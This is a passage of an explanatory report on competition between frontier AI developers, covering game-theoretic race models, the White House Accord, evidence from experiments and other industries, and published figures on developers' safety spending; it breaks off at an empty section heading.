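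These results hold only if stopping is permanent and ends the danger. In practice, a company could resume training soon after pausing, and Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit no longer holds if firms can restart. If existing systems remain dangerous after a firm stops, a firm that already faces a severe risk has less to protect by stopping.

### Three levels of danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, drops both requirements. Its two firms can restart after a pause, while safety research and institutions advance at a steady speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety work can handle, so a pause does not remove the danger until safety work catches up. Advancing exactly as fast as safety work, which the economists call pacing, carries no risk.

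Suppose that a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety advances at half that speed. For simplicity, suppose also that the risk is the same however far the technology is ahead of safety.

If the risk is below 5 percent a year, both firms race. Each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both pace, and the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk they would avoid by pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would prefer to pace and can keep each other to it, but they can also get stuck racing, because a firm that slowed down alone would give up 10 percentage points of growth while its rival kept racing. Above 10 percent, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival always races, so pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

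A common rule would help the firms most at the intermediate level, where it could move them to an outcome both prefer. At the low level, they would not choose a slower pace even if they could agree on one. The public might still want a slower pace, since a catastrophe in this model costs the firms only their future profits, but a government would have to impose it.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

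Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may find out late that a firm has broken its word. With a discount rate of 30 percent a year, the economists' formulas imply that pacing can continue despite a detection delay of about 10 months when the risk is 6 percent a year, and 2.7 years when it is 7.5 percent. A higher risk allows a longer delay because it makes cheating less attractive. The economists suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could shorten the delay.

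### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous technology. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which costs *I*. With probability *p* it is safe and creates a prize *V*, of which the second player gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are

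first player: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

second player: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. A player deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is 100 and goes entirely to the first player, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so a player deploys even though it expects a loss. If each player would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, the payoffs become −330 and −400, so deploying first is still better by 70.

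If neither player deployed, both would get zero. Tan leaves this case out of the comparison because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that holds back may lead its rival to do the same.

A small addition to Tan's model shows how much this assumption matters. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys anyway if a player holds back. With the whole prize going to the first player, deploying is better only if

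*pV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*.

If *q* is 1, the right-hand side is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect, as Tan finds. At any lower value, a larger catastrophe makes deployment less attractive. In the example, a player holds back if *q* is below 65 percent, or below 82.5 percent if the catastrophe would be twice as large. Whether danger deters a developer therefore depends on whether it thinks its restraint would change what its rivals do.

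Tan also shows how a concern for safety can speed up a race. If a player thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, its payoff for coming second is −300 instead of −200, so the player has more reason to deploy first. The worse the player expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger this reason becomes.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes making developers put up money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. He also proposes sharing the prize. In the example, the first player would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players together only if the second received at least about 49 percent of the prize. Inspections could calm the early stages of a race, but Tan warns that a player that sees its rival nearing the finish might rush out an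 unsafe system.

### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

Gan estimates how much one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. Three developers start by devoting 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained share of computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe if one developer slows | Chance of catastrophe if all three slow |
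|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one developer acting alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that a common rule would. Even when it almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. Under other assumptions, they might not slow down at all. With three developers, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving company keeps anyway. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the others have a reason to speed up.

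The 0.06 percent share, which amounts to a near-pause, would maximise the three developers' joint payoff. If a rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

In Gan's model, developers would not keep a voluntary promise to stay at the 0.06 percent share. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the danger too little to be worthwhile for a competing developer, so each would speed up again unless someone enforced the rule. But Gan's developers fix their research share in advance, so they cannot punish a rival for cheating. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can punish cheating, so they can sometimes keep each other to a slower pace without a government.

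### Publishing every discovery

Developers in Gan's model also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability discoveries immediately, because this removes the hazard externality as well as the contest for the prize. When three developers work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. If they share all their discoveries, its extra research brings its own finishing date forward by only a third as much, so it also gets only a third of the benefit.

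Gan notes that publication in practice falls short of this ideal. A company that publishes after a delay still gets a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that work. Published discoveries also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

The model also treats the danger as AI escaping human control, so it leaves out the help that published research might give to criminals. And if rivals can copy research instantly, developers have little reason to pay for it, as Schumpeter feared. Publication slows the race in Gan's model by reducing this incentive, but it could also slow useful research that poses little danger.

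### From OpenAI's charter to the White House Accord

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise did not depend on other companies making the same one, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough. Tan's model suggests that a company that considers itself the safest has a reason to keep racing.

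Company leaders later tied their support for a pause to what rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit the intermediate level of danger, where each firm wants to slow down only if the other does. They are weak evidence of what the companies would do, since a leader can easily agree to a condition that seems unlikely to be met.

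In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed a July statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

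The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covered safety controls but not speed. The US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

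The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text says that turning the steps into law later may make sense. Meta could sign it without contradicting Zuckerberg's statement that he would stay out of a coordinated slowdown, because the accord contains no commitment to slow down. The accord therefore leaves the race as fast as before in Gan's model. The audits could still make development safer by improving safety work, but Gan's model cannot measure how much they improve it.

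The auditors might also see internal models that rivals cannot, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes this kind of visibility as useful. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. Unless the auditors share what they find, a company that wants to slow down still cannot check whether the others are doing the same.

### Incumbents, antitrust law and foreign rivals

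*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fixed costs could have this effect. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. A rule that applies only to developers with very large amounts of computing power would spare most small companies, but not a new rival trying to reach the frontier.

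The effect on the leader depends on the kind of rule. If every developer has to cut research to the same share, they all finish later but in the same order, which protects the company in front. When firms pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader loses its advantage by waiting while the follower catches up. A company may support a rule out of self-interest, but this alone does not show that the rule would fail to reduce the danger.

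Antitrust law is a problem because an agreement between competitors to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan argues for treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. In Gan's economic model, a slower pace frees computing power to serve customers but makes them wait longer for better AI models. The economic model does not include prices, so it cannot be used to compare the value of these two effects.

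A legal limit would not depend on a private agreement between competitors, but laws take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The hardest objection to answer concerns foreign rivals. All six companies that signed the accord are American, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States could lose its lead under an American rule that caused a longer delay. In Gan's model, a three-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to only about 68 percent, assuming that foreign developers add no danger of their own.

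One response is to lengthen American developers' lead over Chinese ones. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His proposals included controls on chip exports to China. If the controls slow Chinese developers, American developers have more time to work on safety without needing an agreement.

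Another reply is that the common rules could include foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh say that both of their models may apply to competition between the United States and China. The same conditions would then apply, so each country would have to be able to detect what the other was doing and believe the other was willing to stop. Tan's warning about a final rush is more serious between countries, because a government may fear for its security as well as its companies' profits.

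### Merging developers or binding them

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, but their model also shows how a common rule could raise safety as much without reducing the number of teams. When no team knows any team's capability, and μ and enmity are both 1, merging five teams into two raises the winner's safety from 20 to 50 percent. Bova and colleagues added to the model a pledge to donate part of an enormous profit. Their formulas imply that, if each team regards a rival's donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, pledging 71 percent of the prize raises the winner's safety as much as the merger does, and pledging 87 percent leads all five teams to choose full safety.

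Bova and colleagues propose that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. They find that companies gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. But the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise to give away a fortune, whereas a merger does not depend on such a promise.

In Gan's results, catastrophe is also less likely with a rule than with fewer developers. The chance is 47 percent for three developers under a rule that delays them by at most 12 months, compared with 53 percent for two developers. This comparison is an imperfect guide to mergers, because Gan removes the third developer's computing power, while a merger would combine it with another company's.

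When firms can already see each other stop developing a technology, how much a merger would further limit development depends on how they compete. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers each firm's costs, two competing firms develop it at most 15 percent further than a monopolist would. In another, where firms compete for shares of a prize, they may develop it about 80 percent further. A merger would therefore limit development only slightly in the first example but could limit it substantially in the second.

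Merging has drawbacks that a common rule can avoid. It leaves fewer independent approaches to safety and fewer rivals to expose a company's failures, and it is hard to reverse if the danger turns out to be small. The merged company would still ignore harm to the public that it does not have to pay for. The main advantage of merging is that the company's managers can see all of its projects and order them to stop, without having to inspect or trust a rival. Merging is therefore most useful where developers cannot verify what the others are doing, provided the merged company's managers want to be careful.

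## Evidence from experiments and other industries

The race, innovation and common-rule views each depend on assumptions about how people behave under competitive pressure. Researchers can check some of these assumptions outside AI companies. They have had volunteers play a simplified AI race for money, and economists have measured how competition changed the quality of work in laboratories, garages and hospitals. Competition lowered quality in most of these industries, but in English hospitals it seems to have increased deaths under one set of rules and reduced them under another.

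### An AI race between two people

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants to play rival companies in a race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

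Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect 61 units each with a 10 percent maximum, 27 with a 60 percent maximum and 7 with a 90 percent maximum.

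The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting data, which guards against picking out a pattern after seeing the results. They expected people to choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

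The figure was 64 percent at a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later. This is weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful, because the groups took part at different times and had different backgrounds. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group facing a maximum risk of 10 percent, but 23 percent of the group facing 60 percent. The difference between the groups' figures was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling.

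The design may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always chose safe development, a single unsafe choice won the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that choice carried a setback risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum was 90 percent. A player who made it could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing safe development.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Participants who had just chosen safe development were more likely to switch to unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it. The rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of switching by 1.9, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. But in the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only a third, and the result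 narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the regression also controlled for the participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

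Every race had two players, so the experiment did not test whether more rivals make people less careful. Nobody played alone, so the results cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Unsafe choices endangered only the person who made them, whereas in the race models one competitor's carelessness can harm everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier tournament experiments that give the race view some indirect support. People often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the reward. Adding equally strong rivals lowers each player's chance of winning, so it might also encourage risk-taking, but the results varied with the rules of the contest.

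### When the reward goes to whoever is first

Scientists also compete to publish first, and in structural biology outsiders can measure the quality of their work. Researchers in this field determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to study how this competition affects quality.

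The researchers predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before scientists started work on it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Rival teams were working on about 10 percent of the high-ranked structures and 6 percent of the low-ranked ones. Scientists finished the high-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The most important proteins therefore tended to get the least careful work.

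Accounting for proteins' size and complexity, which might make promising ones harder to study, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply. Subtracting their decline leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

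The main weakness in this evidence is that structures a rival team was actually working on were no worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists work in secret and respond to the fear of a rival, whether or not one exists. That is plausible, but it means that Hill and Stein's main estimate rests on comparing attractive problems with unattractive ones and inferring that competition explains the difference.

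A randomised survey provides more direct evidence. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a competing team was very unlikely, and others that one was almost certain. The first group expected to spend 17 months finishing the project and the second 11 months. The second group also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six planned precautions, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in nine other fields gave broadly similar answers. However, only about a tenth of the structural biologists responded, and people may not do what they say they would.

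Later teams studied the same proteins again and eventually recovered most of the quality lost to rushing, so the long-run harm was mostly wasted money. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### When customers want the rules bent

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the public, which breathes the exhaust, wants accurate tests. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within a fifth of a mile.

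Each extra rival raised the share of cars that a garage passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals. Bennett and colleagues could not rule out that each rival had the same effect, but their results are unusually direct evidence that the number of competitors matters.

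The study did not observe cheating directly, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few in other ways. Two further comparisons make cheating the likely explanation. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing a car's stored error codes, but this also resets some of the car's internal checks. This was easier to get away with on cars built before 2001, which could pass with two of these checks incomplete, while newer cars could pass with only one. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

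This result supports and qualifies the common-rule view. The law applied to every garage, and the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, yet competition still weakened the testing of older cars. A stricter procedure for newer cars seems to have removed the effect without reducing the number of garages.

Newcomers responded to competition about four times as strongly as established garages. With no rivals nearby, however, their pass rate was about 1 percentage point lower. By these estimates, a newcomer became more lenient than an established garage only when it had more than four rivals.

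Bennett and colleagues also describe a study of credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to judge how risky their bonds are. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. The issuers benefited, but investors received less accurate information.

Carmakers also seem to cheat more when they face more competition. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used measurements of cars' actual emissions, because Volkswagen's cars could detect laboratory tests and behave differently during them. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. Fiercer competition was correlated with more cheating, but car models with many close substitutes may differ in other ways that make cheating attractive.

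Less competition would not necessarily have made the cars cleaner. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room in the boot, which buyers valued, but meant more pollution. The agreement ensured that none of the companies would lose customers to a rival with a bigger boot or be compared with a rival whose cars were cleaner.

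### English hospitals under two sets of rules

From 1991 to 1995, the British government encouraged National Health Service hospitals to compete for contracts from local health authorities and other buyers, who bargained over prices. It played down competition over the next two years and discouraged it after 1997. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes to compare hospitals that had many others within 30 minutes' drive with those that had few.

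Where hospitals faced more competition, death rates among heart attack patients were higher but waiting times were shorter. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had sacrificed what buyers could not observe to improve what they could. Buyers knew the price and how long patients waited, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

In 2006, the government again encouraged hospitals to compete, but this time it set prices centrally, so hospitals had to attract patients in other ways. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared changes in outcomes between areas where patients had several hospitals to choose from and areas where they had few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die, and their treatment cost no more. Carol Propper co-wrote both studies, so a difference between research teams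 probably doesn't explain the opposite results.

The size of the benefit is in dispute. A commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that research of this kind relied on doubtful assumptions, including that hospital records identify heart attacks reliably and that statistical adjustments remove all differences in how ill patients were. The commentator thought competition had a marginal benefit at best. Similar doubts apply to the study of the 1990s, which also used deaths from heart attacks.

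### Whether visibility and harm explain the differences

If customers reward safety only when they can see it and it protects them, competition should have improved hospitals after 2006 and made car testing worse. The table sorts the cases by these two conditions.

| Industry | What buyers could see | Who bore the harm | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Quality scores, once the work was public | Later researchers and funders | Faster but less precise work |
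| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | The public | More lenient tests |
| Carmaking | Price, space and performance, but not emissions on the road | The public | More cheating |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Price and waiting times, but not death rates | Patients | More deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Some information about quality, with prices fixed | Patients | Fewer deaths |

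The pattern fits well in cases where the public bore the harm. Drivers could see exactly what a garage was offering, but this only helped them find one that was lenient about emissions, so better information for customers would not have made the air cleaner.

Where the harm fell on patients, the effect of competition depended on what hospitals were competing over. But the English studies cannot separate the effects of two changes between the 1990s and 2006, when prices stopped being negotiable and more became known about quality. Fixed prices alone are not enough, since New York's garages also had them and competed by being lenient. Fixed prices seem to make providers compete on whatever else customers value, which for patients includes survival.

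Research on American hospitals gives some support to the idea that information matters. Chou and colleagues found in 2014 that public report cards reduced deaths among the sickest heart bypass patients in areas with more competition. Colla and colleagues found that competition reduced deaths from heart attacks, did not affect emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements, and worsened care for people with dementia. Dementia patients may be the least able to compare hospitals or complain about poor treatment, but the study did not test that explanation.

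In structural biology, competition was associated with poorer work even though anyone could look up the quality scores and some users needed precise structures. Scientists received much of their reward for finishing first, before anyone could compare their structure with a better one. Making quality easy to check may therefore do little to protect careful work when the reward for speed is large enough.

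These cases are too few to establish a general rule. Economists chose to study them partly because good data existed, and the cases were sorted after the results were known. Sorting them is still more informative than asking whether competition is good or bad for safety on average, because the average would depend mostly on which industries researchers studied.

### How far these cases resemble frontier AI

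Structural biology is the closest match for a race to a new capability. Skilled teams work in secret, being first brings a large reward, and teams compete for it mainly by spending less time on the work. The survey result, a cut from 17 months to 11, is similar to what the race models predict when a developer fears losing its lead. The comparison is limited because a catastrophe can't be undone the way a careless experiment can be repeated by a later team. A company's managers may also fear a lawsuit or the loss of customers, which are not concerns for a scientist whose protein structure is imprecise.

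New York's garages are more like the outside auditors under the White House Accord than like AI developers. If developers can choose among many competing auditors, an auditor that fails a client may lose its business. In New York, failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return to the garage the following year. Precise test procedures could limit this problem, but auditing a frontier model requires far more judgement than reading a car's error codes.

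A developer's position is more like a garage's when a customer wants help with something that endangers other people, because that customer may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. In New York, however, each extra rival had a small effect, and the first few mattered most. If the same were true of AI, a sixth developer would change the others' behaviour less than the second did. The sixth could still add a danger of its own, as in one version of Gan's model.

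Carmaking also resembles frontier AI in that a few large companies sell complicated products that regulators judge largely by tests. The agreement over tank sizes is a warning about coordination between AI developers, because meetings that help companies agree on stronger precautions could also help them agree on weaker ones. An exemption from antitrust law would need to distinguish between the two kinds of agreement.

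Participants in the experiment could react to what their rival did, as competing developers can. But they saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a developer seldom knows how much testing a rival has skipped. A developer may assume the worst and cut its own testing, or it may never learn of a shortcut that it would have copied. The experiment cannot show which is more likely.

Hospitals after 2006 are a reasonable comparison for product safety. Hospitals in the 1990s are a better comparison for safety against catastrophes, because they competed on price and speed while buyers could not see their death rates. Even so, heart attacks are common enough for economists to detect a change in death rates within a few years, whereas a decline in precautions against an AI catastrophe could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happened.

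## What is known about safety spending at frontier developers

Studies of garages and hospitals can only suggest how AI companies might respond to a rival. Tracking the share of its resources a developer devotes to safety as its lead shrinks would be a more direct test, but no frontier developer regularly publishes that figure. Outsiders have a 2023 promise from OpenAI, a count of publications, one week of figures from Anthropic and Anthropic's share offering document.

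### What each view predicts

If the race view is correct, a developer would devote a smaller share of its spending to safety when a rival catches up. It would cut work on preventing catastrophes first, because customers wouldn't notice those cuts.

Under the innovation view, by contrast, a developer facing competitive pressure should spend more on product safety, to prevent accidents that its business customers would pay to avoid. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes this incentive. The share of the developer's spending that goes to safety may stay the same, however, if it also spends more on capability.

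On the common-rule view, a new rule should affect safety spending more than a new competitor does. Once a rule binds every developer, the share of spending that goes to safety should rise at all of them together. A developer that raises its share alone should struggle to sustain the increase.

Two of the recent models do not predict the safety share, so a fall in real developers' safety shares would neither support nor contradict them. Gan fixes the share at 5 percent, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* safety work advances at a rate the firms cannot influence.

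### What else changed after 2022

Even a complete record of safety shares would be hard to interpret, because much else changed while rivals were catching up.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Growth at that rate can lower safety's share of spending even if nobody cuts safety work, because a company can buy chips for customers faster than it can hire safety researchers.

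Models also became more dangerous. A developer whose model might help someone make a pathogen has to run tests that nobody needed in 2022, so the share of its resources that goes to safety could rise even if it had no rivals. AI systems also took over part of the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. If AI agents do more of the safety research too, safety's share of staff may fall while its share of computing power rises.

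Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They describe most risk management as voluntary, but say a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law. The Trump administration, by contrast, encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to reassure investors about safety and to show them fast growth.

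### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Fortune (2024), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The promise covered a fixed quantity of computing power, so OpenAI could keep it in full while the team's share of the total shrank as the company bought more chips. The wording also left the yearly amount unclear. Quartz reports one insider's complaint that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth under the first reading, or from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent under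 the second.

About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power. It got far less, from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That share is below even the 5 percent reading of the promise, unless OpenAI's total computing power had grown at least two and a half times since the promise was made.

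The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Most of the people who described the shortfall were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Wccftech. OpenAI has since said that it still upholds the commitment. Both accounts could be true if the company counts safety work done outside the team, but checking that would require company-wide figures.

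The episode fits the race view's assumption that safety work competes with other work for scarce resources. It is weaker evidence that rivals caused the shortfall, because the sources compare what the team received with what OpenAI had promised, not with what safety researchers received before competitors drew closer. A company with hundreds of millions of users might also have run short of chips even without rivals.

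### Staff and publications

Departures attract more attention than hiring, so they are a poor guide to how many people work on safety. If a developer loses 10 of its 50 safety researchers and hires 30 others, its safety staff grows by 40 percent. If its total workforce triples over the same period, the share working on safety falls by more than half. Developers do not regularly publish the staff numbers needed to tell whether either has happened. A departure also may not reduce safety work across the industry, because the researcher may move to another developer, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

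Publications are easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model classified each one as safety work or not, based on its title. The share about safety fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

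All three companies faced closer rivals over this period, so rivalry alone cannot easily explain why safety's share of their posts moved in different directions. The fall at Anthropic may have little to do with its safety work. According to the analysis, the company's capability researchers may simply have begun to publish more. If a company goes from 8 safety posts out of 10 to 20 out of 40, safety's share falls from 80 to 50 percent even though it publishes two and a half times as many safety posts. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long study, and the three companies have different standards for what they post.

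### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic released a more direct measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. AI-driven research used about 12 percent. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and also cites a 2024 article in which Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

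The 6 percent figure excludes computing used to serve customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research and development accounted for 73 percent, safety's share of all computing was about 4.4 percent. If free users and internal use took up much of that 73 percent, and research and development accounted for only half of the total, safety's share was 3 percent.

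These figures are near the 5 percent that Gan assumes, but one company's figure for one week cannot show what is typical. By Gan's formula, a developer that devoted 3 percent to safety would accumulate safety knowledge about 11 percent more slowly than one that devoted 5 percent.

#### Larger amounts, unknown shares

Gan finds in Anthropic's accounts that its spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The amount spent on safety probably rose too. If research took a similar share of the total in both years, safety spending rose unless safety had taken about 24 percent or more of research computing in 2025. Whether safety's share rose or fell cannot be calculated, because Anthropic's estimate of that share covers only one week in 2026.

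R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, safety spending would be about $580 million. This estimate is of limited use because it assumes that safety's share of salaries and other costs is the same as its share of computing.

OpenAI's total spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI found that rising revenue and funding had allowed both companies to expand their computing power faster than the world's total computing power grew. OpenAI may therefore have increased the amount it spends on safety while reducing safety's share of its spending, but outsiders can't calculate that share because they have no company-wide figure for safety spending.

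Whether safety's share of spending appears to rise or fall can depend on which total it is measured against. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had stayed at 6 percent of research computing, its share of all computing would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent, even with no computing shifted from safety research to capability research.

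### What Anthropic told investors

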